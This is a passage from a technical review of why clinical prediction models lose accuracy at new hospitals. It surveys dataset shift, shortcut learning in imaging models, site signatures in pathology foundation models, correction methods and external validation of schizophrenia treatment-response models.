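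The condition is most plausible when the predictors are effects of the disease, such as symptoms. When the predictors are causes of the disease, the correction can do harm. Suppose smokers everywhere have a 10% risk of some disease and other people have a 1% risk. The prevalence will be 5.5% at a hospital where half the patients smoke and 1.9% at one where a tenth do. A model developed at the first hospital that uses smoking status needs no correction at the second, because a smoker's risk is 10% at both. Correcting for prevalence would wrongly cut a smoker's predicted risk to 3.6%. A team therefore has to know why the prevalence differs, which it can't work out from the two prevalence figures alone.

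### Different patients under one diagnosis

Patients who share a diagnosis may have fallen ill for different reasons. Sepsis can begin in the lungs, the urinary tract or the abdomen, and a heart attack can result from a ruptured plaque or an arterial spasm. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, point out that some conditions are collections of subtypes, some of which are easier to predict than others.

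For example, suppose a condition has two causes, and a model detects 90% of the patients with the first cause but only 30% of those with the second. If the first cause accounts for 80% of cases at the hospital that built the model, its sensitivity there is 78%. At a hospital where the first cause accounts for 20% of cases, its sensitivity is 42%, even though the model is the same and each form of the disease looks the same in the data. The prevalence correction can't fix this, because the overall P(*X*|*Y*) has changed.

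A model may also do better at a new hospital that sees more of the easy subtype. Lasko and colleagues warn that someone could exploit this by filling a test set with easy cases. *From admission to discharge*, a review of software that reads clinical text, notes that a subgroup can also have links between its features and its label that do not hold outside it.

A model that predicts who will respond to a treatment can also be wrong at a new hospital if an unmeasured trait is more or less common there. For example, a drug might help 60% of patients who have a certain gene variant and 10% of those who don't. If half the patients in a trial carry the variant but nobody tests for it, 35% will respond. A model built on that trial can do no better than predict 35% for patients whose records are otherwise alike, although each patient's real chance is either 60% or 10%. At a hospital where only 10%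 of these patients carry the variant, the model would still predict 35%, but only 15% would respond.

The hidden factor may also affect the recorded data. For example, a gene variant might alter both a blood result and the response to the drug. If the variant becomes rarer, which Butler and colleagues would call a confounder shift, P(*X*), P(*Y*) and P(*Y*|*X*) can all change at once, even though the variant still affects each carrier the same way.

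### Why more patients from the same hospital do not help

A larger sample reduces chance error. With 100 similar patients in the drug trial, the estimated response rate of 35% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points, and with 10,000 it would be about 1 point. But the correct rate for the second hospital is 15%, and adding patients from the trial's population would not bring the estimate closer to it.

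Ren and colleagues had 18,772 stays from Massachusetts General in Boston, enough to estimate very precisely that each extra day in hospital went with slightly lower odds of readmission (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.978 to 0.984). Another 100,000 stays from the same hospital would narrow that interval, but the estimate would still be wrong for Brigham and Women's, also in Boston, where longer stays went with higher odds. A more flexible model might even do worse at Brigham and Women's, because with enough data it can learn the peculiarities of Massachusetts General in more detail.

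Testing patients for the gene variant would let the model make separate predictions for carriers and non-carriers, which would be right at both hospitals if the variant was the only thing that differed. Data from several hospitals can at least show which relations vary, but a model trained on them may still have learned only about those hospitals. Lasko and colleagues say that adding a new site's data to the training and test sets typically raises performance there to the original level, but that performance at a third site can still be close to random.

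### The argument that failure is normal

Lasko and colleagues argue that developers should expect a clinical model to do worse at a new site, however careful they have been. Their argument depends mainly on sources of failure inherent in the way hospitals produce data, rather than those developers can control, such as overfitting, leakage and mismatched definitions.

Medical records show disease only indirectly. At every hospital, a heart attack kills heart muscle because the blood supply fails. Doctors rarely see the muscle dying, so they rely on blood results, heart tracings and the patient's account of the pain. Each entry exists because someone chose to do a test, at a certain time, with certain equipment. These choices depend on the hospital's staff, patients, routines and financial incentives, and a model trained on the entries learns about the disease and the choices together. Because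 hospitals differ in what they record, when and how, Lasko and colleagues doubt that any recorded variable is stable across sites.

In the Boston laboratory tests that Agniel and colleagues studied, the timing of an order often predicted survival better than the result did. A powerful model can also learn to use clues such as which machine took an X-ray or which doctor ordered a test. Lasko and colleagues consider this legitimate, since a radiologist also wants to know who ordered an X-ray and why, and the information improves predictions at that hospital. But at another hospital, the same clue may have no predictive value or may predict the opposite outcome.

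The problem is decades old. In 1961, Homer Warner built a probabilistic model to diagnose congenital heart disease, and it failed on outside data. Researchers who followed up his work with data from three sites had similar trouble and blamed differences in the conditional probabilities. By 1981, Tim de Dombal, another pioneer of computer diagnosis, doubted that anyone could use one site's data to build a diagnostic program that worked at others. Warner's model was very simple, so the complexity of modern models can't be the whole explanation.

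Lasko and colleagues present an argument rather than an experiment, and they know of no study that measures how much failure comes from inherent sources and how much from avoidable mistakes. Models sometimes transfer well. When Ren and colleagues took a random forest trained at McLean Hospital and tested it at Massachusetts General, its AUROC was nearly identical to that of Massachusetts General's own model. It is also hard to predict which transfers will fail. *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models* reports only a low correlation between the measured size of the shift between hospitals and the loss of performance. Lasko and colleagues' argument is therefore a better reason to test every model at every site than to assume that a particular model will fail.

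Lasko and colleagues propose splitting a model into two parts. Each hospital would train a process model on its own data to infer the patient's underlying state from the local records. All hospitals would share a disease model that makes predictions from that state.

Lasko and colleagues knew of no full implementation of the approach, but a system for retinal scans comes close. It decided which patients to refer to a specialist, with an error rate of 5.5% on the type of scanner it was built for and 46% on another type. The system already used one network to map the layers of tissue and another to make the diagnosis from the map. Retraining only the mapping network on images from the new scanner cut the error rate on that scanner to 3%. This was possible because the developers knew that the hidden state was the layers of tissue, and could label them by hand. Nobody can outline sepsis on a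 scan in this way, so it is unclear how well the approach would work on health records. Lasko and colleagues accept that retraining or adjusting a whole model at each site can also be practical and effective.

### What causal knowledge can correct

Other researchers are more hopeful that developers can anticipate shifts if they know the causes. Butler and colleagues argue that a purely statistical description of a shift is often ambiguous. If heart rates are higher at a new hospital, for instance, the patients may be sicker or the monitors may read high. A team should recalibrate the readings only if the monitors are wrong.

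Researchers have had a dispute of this kind over a well-known pneumonia model, which was trained on hospital patients in the 1990s to identify people who could safely stay at home. In the data, pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals often sent them straight to intensive care. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, treat this as dataset shift caused by the admission policy. If the data had included admission to intensive care, a model could have accounted for it and made predictions that did not depend on the policy.

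Lasko and colleagues think the real mistake was that the model estimated the chance of survival with hospital care, when its users wanted to know the chance without it. Their explanation seems better, because every patient in the training data was in hospital. Knowing who went to intensive care would still not show what happens to people at home.

Butler and colleagues describe another way asthma can look protective. Suppose a specialist hospital admits only very ill patients. Someone with heart failure alone must have a severe case to be admitted, but someone who also has severe asthma may be admitted with milder heart failure. Among admitted patients, those with asthma will have a lower risk of readmission for heart failure, although asthma does nothing to protect the heart. Data on intensive care would not help here. The remedy is to weight each patient by 1 divided by their chance of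 admission, and estimating that chance requires data on people the hospital did not admit.

To analyze these differences, researchers draw a causal diagram with arrows from causes to effects and mark the parts that vary between hospitals. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) gives the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking raises the risk of both cancer and heart disease, and doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers for their hearts, but the records do not include smoking. Aspirin use in this data is therefore a sign that a patient smokes, and the strength of that sign depends on the hospital's prescribing policy.

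A model that left out aspirin and used only chest pain would still be affected by the policy. Aspirin relieves chest pain, so the share of cancer patients who report pain also depends on how many of them take aspirin. With ordinary selection of predictors, the only stable option is to use none and give every patient the average risk.

Subbaswamy and colleagues get around this with what they call graph surgery. They calculate the prediction as if the hospital had assigned aspirin to patients regardless of whether they smoked, which makes the risk of cancer proportional to

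P(cancer) × P(chest pain | cancer, aspirin)

The model still uses aspirin to explain why a patient might have little pain, but no longer uses it as a clue to smoking. The result does not change with the prescribing policy, as long as the diagram is right and cancer is equally common at both hospitals.

The main corrections, and what a team needs for each, are:

| What differs at the new hospital | Possible correction | What the team needs |
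|---|---|---|
| Only the mix of patients | Give more weight to training patients who resemble the new ones | Details of the new patients, but not their outcomes |
| Only the prevalence | Multiply the odds by the ratio of prior odds | The new prevalence |
| How staff or machines measure a predictor | Convert the new measurements to the old scale or codes | The relation between the two measurements |
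| Who gets admitted | Weight patients by 1 divided by their chance of admission | Data on people who were not admitted |
| Prescribing or testing policy | Drop the affected predictors, or use graph surgery | A diagram of causes and of what varies |
| P(*Y*\|*X*), for unknown reasons | Refit the model | Outcomes of patients at the new hospital |

Each correction assumes that nothing else has changed, which is rarely true. In *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, Ploddi, Martin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 18 papers on building models that transfer better and concluded that weighting patients by their resemblance to the target population does not work when P(*Y*|*X*) differs between populations. Ren and colleagues tried weighting on their four hospitals and saw no improvement, which is unsurprising because longer stays had opposite effects at different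 hospitals. In a sepsis study in the review, weighting consistently improved the AUROC but not always the calibration.

The causal methods in the review all require researchers to know in advance which relations are stable. This knowledge has to come mostly from clinicians, and Butler and colleagues admit that causal diagrams of real systems are often wrong or incomplete. Some influences, such as performance targets and professional norms, may be impossible to draw. Even with a correct diagram, an unrecorded variable can make the required quantity impossible to calculate from the available data.

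### What stable relations cost in accuracy

A model that leaves out unstable relations loses whatever they contribute to its predictions. In their 2019 paper, Subbaswamy and colleagues measured this loss on 17,379 hourly records from a bicycle hire scheme. They treated each season as a separate environment, training models on one and testing them on the other three. One model used all the weather data to predict the number of rentals, and the other used only humidity and wind speed, which an algorithm had identified as stable.

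| | All weather data | Stable predictors only |
|---|---|---|
| Median squared error, same season | 37 | 41 |
| Average squared error, other seasons | 51 | 58 |
| Range of errors, other seasons | 105 | 35 |

The stable model was less accurate on average, even in new seasons, but its performance varied much less. In simulations where the researchers controlled how much the environments differed, the model that used everything had a lower average error than the stable model under about two thirds of their assumptions, but a higher worst-case error under all of them. Bicycle hire data are a poor guide to the size of this trade-off in medicine, and experiments on medical data are a better one.

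Removing unstable variables could do much more harm in medicine. If nearly every entry in a health record depends on local practice, as Lasko and colleagues believe, removing the unstable ones could leave a model with almost no inputs. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* raises a different objection. Some training methods force a model's predictions to be independent of certain variables, which can be undesirable when those variables cause the outcome, as they often do in medicine.

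Butler and colleagues suggest deciding case by case whether a model should use information that depends on a clinic's policies. In one of their examples, a model predicts severe dementia within two years from a blood marker and from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for Alzheimer's symptoms. At a clinic that prescribes donepezil only in advanced cases, a prescription is a strong sign that severe dementia is near. A model that had learned this pattern would overestimate the risk for patients taking the drug at a clinic that prescribes it early. If the clinics' policies are similar, keeping the prescription in the model may do little harm and improve its predictions. If they differ a lot, the team should rely on the marker alone. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to know in advance which case applies, and suggest stress-testing the model to see how sensitive it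 is to the prescribing policy.

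## Experiments on what models learn and whether better training helps

Two hospitals usually differ in many ways at once, so researchers cannot tell from a fall in accuracy alone which difference caused it. They can narrow down the cause by changing one thing in the data or the model and keeping the rest the same. In many such experiments, they look for shortcuts, which are features, such as the make of scanner, that are correlated with the disease in the training data but are not signs of it.

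### A pneumonia model that recognised the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known experiment, which used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The researchers trained neural networks on X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai in New York, or both, then tested them on new patients from those two systems and from Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. One likely reason is that most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from inpatients too unwell to travel to the radiology department.

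The network trained on both hospitals had an AUROC of 0.931 on new patients from the two together, but 0.805 on the Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 on the NIH patients alone. A model can do better on a mixture than on either part because AUROC compares pairs of patients, one with pneumonia and one without. In about three quarters of the pairs here, the patient with pneumonia was from Mount Sinai and the other was from the NIH, so anything that distinguishes the two hospitals will rank those pairs correctly. Ranking patients by hospital, without using the images, gave an AUROC of 0.861.

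A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. The metal tokens that technicians use to mark left and right helped, but most regions of a typical NIH image were enough on their own to identify the hospital. Training at a single hospital does not remove the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network could always distinguish portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department, which used another manufacturer's machines. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%).

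To test whether the networks exploited such differences, Zech and colleagues put together five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The overall rate of pneumonia was always 5%, and only its division between the hospitals changed:

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai / NIH | AUROC, new patients from both | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
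| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did better on patients from the two training hospitals as the rates became more unequal, but it did not improve in Indiana. The imbalance is the obvious cause of the improvement, since the sets had the same size and overall prevalence. It is less certain that the imbalance made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia. The 95% confidence intervals overlap, at 0.552 to 0.730 for the lowest Indiana result and 0.645 to 0.819 for the balanced set.

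Overfitting does not explain this pattern, because the shortcut worked on new patients as long as they came from the same hospitals.

### Covid-19 models that read the labels on the film

Many developers of the early Covid-19 models took their positive and negative X-rays from different sources, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced this approach in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, using 408 Covid-19 X-rays, mostly cropped from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 older X-rays from the NIH. Their networks did very well on held-out images from these sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia in Spain.

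They then checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler models had the same gap, so the size of the network did not explain it. The publications might have shown unusually clear cases, so the team relabeled the Valencia patients, counting them as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of Covid-19, and the gap remained. Performance also dropped greatly when they trained on the Valencia data and tested on the first set, even though the Valencia patients with and without Covid-19 came from the same region.

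The most direct evidence came from editing the images. The researchers swapped the small markers that show left and right between a Covid-19 patient's X-ray and another patient's. The swap multiplied the other patient's predicted odds of Covid-19 by about a million and divided the Covid-19 patient's by about 280. Swapping random patches of the same size almost never had as large an effect. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the predicted odds, because the two sources had positioned patients differently.

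The networks did use some real signs of disease. DeGrave and colleagues trained a second kind of network to turn negative X-rays into positive ones, and it changed the markers but also made the lungs cloudier, as Covid-19 does. They concluded that only a minority of the original networks' performance came from real signs of the disease.

They also found that some shortcuts could still work at another hospital. Networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had passed from front to back, at both the original hospitals and new ones. Staff often take X-rays of very ill patients from front to back at the bedside, so a model that relied on this could pass an external validation without detecting any disease. A model that performs equally well at a new hospital may therefore still be using the wrong information, although a drop in performance is good evidence of a problem.

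Researchers have since developed ways to look for particular shortcuts in advance. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to only one property of an image, such as its sharpness. If such a network can separate patients with Covid-19 from those without, the dataset contains that shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular dataset assembled by computer scientists, but found neither in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method can't rule out shortcuts that nobody has thought to test for. *RoentMod* (2025) presents software that edits real chest X-rays to change what they show, and reports signs that leading models that diagnose many conditions at once also use shortcuts. Its developers suspect that these models treat one condition as evidence of another because the two often occur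 together.

### When separating the patients is not enough

Shortcuts also occur with data other than images and models other than neural networks. In *When Participant Disjoint Validation Is Not Enough to Establish Generalization*, Sifat, Akter and colleagues (2026) used logistic regression to identify Parkinson's disease from 159 measurements of how people walked across a pressure-sensitive mat. The 133 participants came from three sites. All 49 people from the first site had Parkinson's, all 49 from the second were controls, and only the third site, in Seattle, had both (16 with the disease and 19 without).

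The researchers used cross-validation and divided the data by participant, so by the usual standards this was a clean internal validation. They also ran the same procedure on a model that knew only which site each person came from:

| Information used | Tested on | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Walking | All sites | 0.882 |
| Site | All sites | 0.955 |
| Age and sex | All sites | 0.755 |
| Site, age, sex and walking | All sites | 0.950 |
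| Walking | Seattle, after training in Seattle | 0.668 |
| Walking | Seattle, after training at the other two sites | 0.576 |

Knowing the site was more useful than knowing how a person walked, and adding the walking data to site, age and sex brought no improvement. Using the same equipment, software and protocol at each site had not removed the problem, because the people differed. Controls at the second site had an average age of 79, while patients at the first site averaged 66, so a model could do fairly well by recognising how older people walk.

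The study shows that the figure of 0.882 can't be taken as evidence that the model detects Parkinson's. It doesn't show that walking contains no information about the disease. With only 35 people in Seattle, the confidence interval for the AUROC of 0.668 runs from 0.477 to 0.836, a range that includes both guessing and a useful model. Any team that pools patients from several hospitals could easily run the same check with a model based on site alone.

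### Hospital signatures in pretrained models

Since about 2023, many developers of imaging models have started with a foundation model instead of training a network from scratch for each task. A foundation model is a large network already trained on huge numbers of unlabelled images. It converts each new image into a list of numbers called features, and the developers train a small classifier on those features. A foundation model for pathology may have been trained on tissue images from many laboratories, so one might expect its features to describe the tissue and not the laboratory.

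There is also reason to expect the opposite, because training without labels teaches a network to capture any difference between images, including differences in stain and scanner, as Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology*. They tested 20 pathology foundation models on tissue from 34 medical centres and found weaknesses in all of them. According to a summary by BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where several of the researchers work, a simple classifier could identify the hospital from the models' features with 88 to 98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier labelled a clearly malignant piece of tissue as normal with high confidence because it came from a hospital that the classifier associated with healthy tissue. An earlier study of ten models, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*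 (2025), found that mistakes about the type of cancer could be traced to images of other cancers from the same hospital.

These studies compare different patients at different hospitals, so real differences in tissue could explain part of the signal. Henriksen, Skrede and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling clinical use of foundation models in histopathology*, ruled this out by scanning the same slides on five scanners. They used tissue from 2,875 people with bowel cancer. For each person, they also had a second slide that another laboratory had cut, stained and scanned. A simple classifier trained on slides from a different trial correctly identified the scanner 98.6% to 100% of the time, depending on the foundation model.

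This affected predictions about patients. The team trained classifiers to predict survival and compared their predictions for two slides from the same person. The predicted category agreed for 90 to 93% of pairs with six of the eight foundation models, and for about 86% and 80% with the other two. For some patients, the predicted outcome therefore depended on which machine scanned the tissue or which laboratory prepared it.

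Sharma and Tapadiva (2026) got a more drastic result with blood-cell images in *Can You Trust Frozen Hematology Foundation Models under Acquisition Shift?* They took 15 pretrained networks, trained a simple classifier on the features of each to recognise five types of white blood cell in one dataset, and tested it on three others. The macro-F1, which averages the F1 score over the cell types, was between 0.98 and 0.997 on held-out images from the original dataset and 34 to 72% lower on the other datasets. The scores on the original dataset may be somewhat too high, because the researchers lacked patient identities and had to split the data by image rather than by patient.

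The classifiers also became badly overconfident, with the average gap between their confidence and accuracy rising from 0.004 to 0.35. The network that ranked first on the original dataset ranked tenth of 15 on the most different one, even though its pretraining had included that dataset. Two versions of this network misclassified most lymphocytes in that dataset as neutrophils.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance* reports more encouraging results from an experiment on soft tissue tumours in which researchers varied the stain and the scanner. Several foundation models were robust to these changes, especially when the training data included a few slides with different staining.

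### Whether a visible signature does harm

A classifier's ability to identify the hospital from a model's features shows that the features contain that information, but not where it came from or whether a diagnostic model will use it. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, investigated its source using brain scans of 546 people from six sites and a score on which 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Features from a network pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans predicted the site with a score of 0.948. Features from the same network with random, untrained weights scored 0.956. Shrinking each scan to a blurred cube of 12 × 12 × 12 points and using no network gave 0.95. The site was already easy to identify from the scans, and pretraining neither created nor removed that information.

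Adjusting for age, sex and diagnosis hardly changed the result, so these differences between the people scanned explain little of it. Other differences, such as how much people moved in the scanner, may still matter. Rahbar also found no reliable sign that pretraining helped to predict age, sex or autism. However, all the networks predicted these poorly, so the comparison might have missed a real benefit.

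A more useful question is whether the hospital or the disease has more influence on the features. Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, proposed a measure for this. For each image, they calculate

margin = (*h* − *b*) / (*h* + *b*)

where

- *b* is the average distance, in the features, to the five nearest images that show the same kind of tissue but come from other hospitals;
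- *h* is the average distance to the five nearest images that show a different kind of tissue but come from the same hospital.

The margin is positive if the tissue matters more and negative if the hospital does. In a collection of 20,400 images of normal tissue and tumours, all 20 pathology models had features that could be used to identify both the tissue and the hospital very accurately, but their margins differed widely. The hospital mattered at least as much as the tissue for 13% of images in the best model and 99% in the worst.

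Grisi and colleagues then introduced a shortcut by training classifiers on data in which tumours came increasingly from particular hospitals. Models with a lower median margin lost more accuracy, and the rank correlation between the two was 0.88 to 0.93 across three collections. The margin therefore gives some indication of how easily a model will learn a shortcut. The correlation dropped to between 0.64 and 0.85 at hospitals that were not in the training data, where other differences also affect the results. The researchers say their measure does not replace external validation.

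### Training on several hospitals

The most obvious remedy is to train on patients from more places. In the pneumonia experiment, the network trained on data from both the NIH and Mount Sinai had an AUROC of 0.815 in Indiana, compared with 0.725 for the network trained only at the NIH and 0.756 for the one trained only at Mount Sinai. The confidence intervals overlap, so the advantage may be due to chance. The experiment is often cited as a warning against pooling data, because the pooled network also had the largest drop, from an internal AUROC of 0.931. But that drop doesn't make it a worse model, because its internal result was inflated and a new hospital needs a model that performs well on its own patients.

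The experiment with artificial rates suggests a safer way to pool data. When pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, knowing the hospital did not help predict it, and Zech and colleagues found no gap between the internal and external results. A team can sample patients so that the disease is equally common at each site, though this means discarding some data. It can't do so if one site has only patients with the disease and another has only people without it, as with two of the Parkinson's sites.

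Adding training data from more sites can reduce accuracy. *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings* (2026) used features from a pretrained network to diagnose attention deficit hyperactivity disorder from brain scans. In one case, training on two sites together gave lower accuracy than training on either alone. Pooling data also did not fix the poor performance of models that predict who will respond to treatment in schizophrenia trials, which the next section describes.

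With genetic data, the difficulty is often that hospitals test different genes. A common solution is to use only the genes that every hospital tests, which wastes information. *SHIFT* (Yavuz, Erdur and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to predict cancer patients' survival while hiding a random share of each patient's genes, up to half, so that the model learned to use whatever was available. On patients from other hospitals, the model compared well with standard methods that fill in missing values. Adding patients with very incomplete data to the training set could also improve the results, so a hospital that tests fewer genes may still be worth including.

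### Making the data look alike

Developers can try to remove differences in the data (harmonisation) or add artificial ones during training (augmentation) instead of collecting more varied data. In pathology, harmonisation usually means adjusting the colours of every slide to a common standard. Henriksen and colleagues cite studies in which the features of foundation models still carried traces of the individual slide after this adjustment. Kömen and colleagues found that colour adjustment and statistical corrections to the features reduced the risk of errors due to the hospital but did not eliminate it.

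A statistical correction can also remove information that helps the model classify cells. One method rescales each feature so that its average and spread at the new laboratory match those in the training data. It requires no labels, and Sharma and Tapadiva found that it improved blood cell recognition when each cell type was equally common in the new images. But most white cells in real blood are neutrophils, so the average mainly describes neutrophils, and the correction adjusts for differences in the mix of cells as if the equipment had caused them. With a realistic mix, it lowered the macro-F1 by 0.07.

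The two researchers then had the classifier guess each cell's type first, averaged each type separately, and gave the types equal weight. This raised the macro-F1 by 0.059 on average and helped in all 18 combinations of dataset and cell mix they tried, although not for every network in each. It gave about 61% of the improvement that knowing the true cell types would have given, but did much less to reduce the overconfidence.

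Overconfidence was hard to correct without labels from the new laboratory. A standard correction divides the classifier's raw scores by a constant. When Sharma and Tapadiva chose the constant using the original dataset, the gap between confidence and accuracy fell only from 0.35 to 0.32. Choosing it with labelled cells from the new dataset reduced the gap to 0.07. A laboratory may therefore need some labelled images of its own before it can trust the model's probabilities, and perhaps again whenever it updates the model.

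Rahbar tried to remove information about the site from brain-scan features by repeatedly training a classifier to predict the site and deleting the information it used. This didn't hurt performance when the task was to predict a single label for each person, but it hurt performance considerably when the task was to outline brain structures. Information that identifies a site evidently overlaps with information about anatomy, and whether a model can do without it depends on the task.

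Some evidence supports augmentation. Bøe, Kleppe and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptations for increased Generalization in Foundation Model features*, added a small trainable component to a pathology model and trained it on heavily altered images. The resulting features showed fewer signs of which dataset an image came from, but that doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate at a new hospital.

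### Rewarding agreement between scanners

A third approach changes what the training procedure rewards. Ordinary training rewards a model only for matching the labels, which it can do by using a shortcut instead of a real sign of disease. Some methods therefore add a penalty when the model treats hospitals or scanners differently. DeGrave and colleagues note that methods that try to make features identical across data sources can't work when the source matches the diagnosis perfectly, because removing all information about the source would also remove the information about the diagnosis.

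Scanning the same tissue on several machines avoids this problem, since any difference between the images must be technical. Henriksen and colleagues used such scans to train bowel cancer classifiers with two added penalties. The first applied when the model's features for the same spot of tissue differed between scanners, or were too similar to features from other patients' tissue. The second applied when the model's predictions for the same slide differed between scanners.

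They compared this with ordinary training for all eight foundation models. In predicting survival, average agreement between slides from the same patient rose above 95% for six models, and accuracy stayed the same or improved. In predicting whether an early cancer had spread to the lymph nodes, accuracy improved for all eight. Virchow2 changed the most, with its AUROC rising from 0.64 to 0.73 and its agreement from 83% to 97%. A plausible explanation is that the scanner had added noise, and ignoring it left the classifier with better information.

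Penalties that were too strong made the predictions still more consistent but less accurate, as they would be if a model gave every patient the same score. The best strength ranged from 7.5 to 150 depending on the foundation model and task, so a team needs separate data to choose it. Henriksen and colleagues chose the strength using data from another trial, but those data included the same five scanners as the test. Their results are therefore stronger evidence about new patients than about new scanners.

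*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes SPECTRA, a similar method that adjusts the foundation model itself, so that developers can reuse the adjusted model for any task. The training data are 91 scans of the same block of tissue samples, one for each combination of 13 stains and seven scanners. The model is given a small square of tissue under one combination and must find the same square among 900 under another. All 900 have the same stain and scanner, so the model can only succeed by recognising the tissue.

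The researchers held back two scanners and three stains for testing. Seven foundation models found the right square among 256 on a different scanner between 75% and 98% of the time before the training, and more than 99% of the time after it. Every model's average results also improved on two sets of medical tasks not used in training, one on predicting gene activity and the other on classifying slides. However, calibration got worse for several models.

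### Whether larger models solve the problem

These methods would be unnecessary if a model learned to ignore the differences between hospitals just by training on data from enough of them. Kömen and colleagues did find that larger models trained on more varied data were among the most robust, as were models trained on images together with written reports. *Benchmarking foundation models as feature extractors for weakly supervised computational pathology* (2025) compared the performance of such models and concluded that variety may matter more than quantity.

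But scale alone has not been enough. Grisi and colleagues also tested a network trained on everyday photographs rather than pathology images. On the tumour images, 11 of the 20 pathology models had a lower median margin than this network, meaning they were more dominated by the hospital. How developers train the final classifier can matter more than which foundation model they choose. In the bowel cancer study, even the least consistent foundation model gave more consistent predictions with the penalties than the most consistent one did without them.

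### Whether a fairness correction travels

Imaging models can also pick up a patient's race, sex or age from an image and use it as a shortcut, which can lead to more missed diagnoses in some groups than in others. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied this in chest X-rays, skin images and eye images, including six X-ray datasets from around the world. They confirmed that the models used demographic shortcuts, and that existing correction methods could narrow the gaps between groups on new patients from the same source as the training data.

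The corrections did not reliably hold up at other hospitals. A model with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on its original data often did not have the best balance on data from other hospitals. The models that stayed fairest there tended to be those whose features contained the least demographic information. This pattern is helpful for choosing among models, but it does not always hold, so a hospital still has to check on its own patients to know whether a model misses more disease in one group.

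### Choosing a method before seeing the next hospital

A remedy is only useful if developers can choose it without knowing the results at the hospital where they will use it. Researchers running an experiment usually have those results and can easily let them influence the choice. The SPECTRA study ran its training for 500 steps and kept the versions that scored best on the benchmark of Kömen and colleagues, which comes from other hospitals. All the versions it kept were from steps 100 to 200. The study then reports large improvements on that same benchmark. These are likely to be somewhat too high, because the best score among several versions is partly due to chance. Its results on the other medical tasks are more convincing, because the study did not use them to choose which versions to keep.

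Performance on the original data is a poor guide to which network will do best on new data. Sharma and Tapadiva trained networks on each of four blood-cell datasets in turn and tested them on the other three. In 8 of the 12 cases, the network that did best on the original dataset was not the best on the new one. They also tried choosing a network by a statistic of its predictions on unlabelled new images. This worked almost perfectly when all cell types were equally common, but with an uneven mix, the chosen network's macro-F1 was 0.25 to 0.37 below the best network's.

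Testing models on artificially altered images can also mislead. The blood-cell network that fell from first to tenth place was unaffected when the researchers altered the stain colours by computer, yet it did badly on images from a real laboratory with another scanner, so the simulated change was evidently not the one that mattered. Experiments that scan the same tissue on several machines are more realistic, but they leave out differences in the patients, who gets tested, and what doctors count as the disease.

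Sharma and Tapadiva recommend choosing networks by their performance on data from several representative sources. With four hospitals, for instance, a team could train on two, use the third to choose among methods, and test only the final choice on the fourth.

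## Tests of finished models on patients from other trials and hospitals

External validation measures the combined effect on a model's performance of everything that differs between two hospitals or trials. One of the most thorough such tests used clinical trials, which should be an easy case because they follow written protocols and measure outcomes the same way at every site.

### Five trials of antipsychotic drugs

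Antipsychotic drugs do too little for up to 30% of people in a first episode of schizophrenia, and for more than half of those who have relapsed. A model that could identify these patients in advance might spare them weeks on a drug that won't help. In *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models*, Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues (2024) tried to build one from five trials run between 2004 and 2009 at 194 sites on four continents. Two trials enrolled adults with chronic schizophrenia, one enrolled teenagers, one enrolled older adults, and one enrolled adults in their first episode. All five compared an antipsychotic with a placebo and used the same scale to rate symptoms.

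Of the 1,962 patients, 1,513 had a rating after four weeks. About a third of these were in remission by then, and the model had to predict which ones. The model used 217 predictors, including age, psychiatric history, symptom ratings, and blood and urine tests. Some predictors combined the treatment with another variable, so that the model could learn that a drug worked better for some patients than for others. The researchers used an elastic net, a form of regression that combines the lasso with a second penalty on large weights. They tried 400 combinations of penalty settings and chose the best by cross-validation. They had registered the design in 2016, before they had access to the data.

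They tested the models in four ways and reported balanced accuracy, for which 0.5 is guessing:

| Patients used for the test | Mean balanced accuracy | Range | Better than chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training patients themselves | 0.72 | 0.66 to 0.77 | 5 of 5 |
| Held-out patients from the same trial (cross-validation) | 0.60 | 0.56 to 0.67 | 3 of 5 |
| Patients from another trial | 0.54 | 0.48 to 0.61 | 3 of 20 |
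| Patients from the fifth trial, after training on the other four | 0.54 | 0.50 to 0.58 | 2 of 5 |

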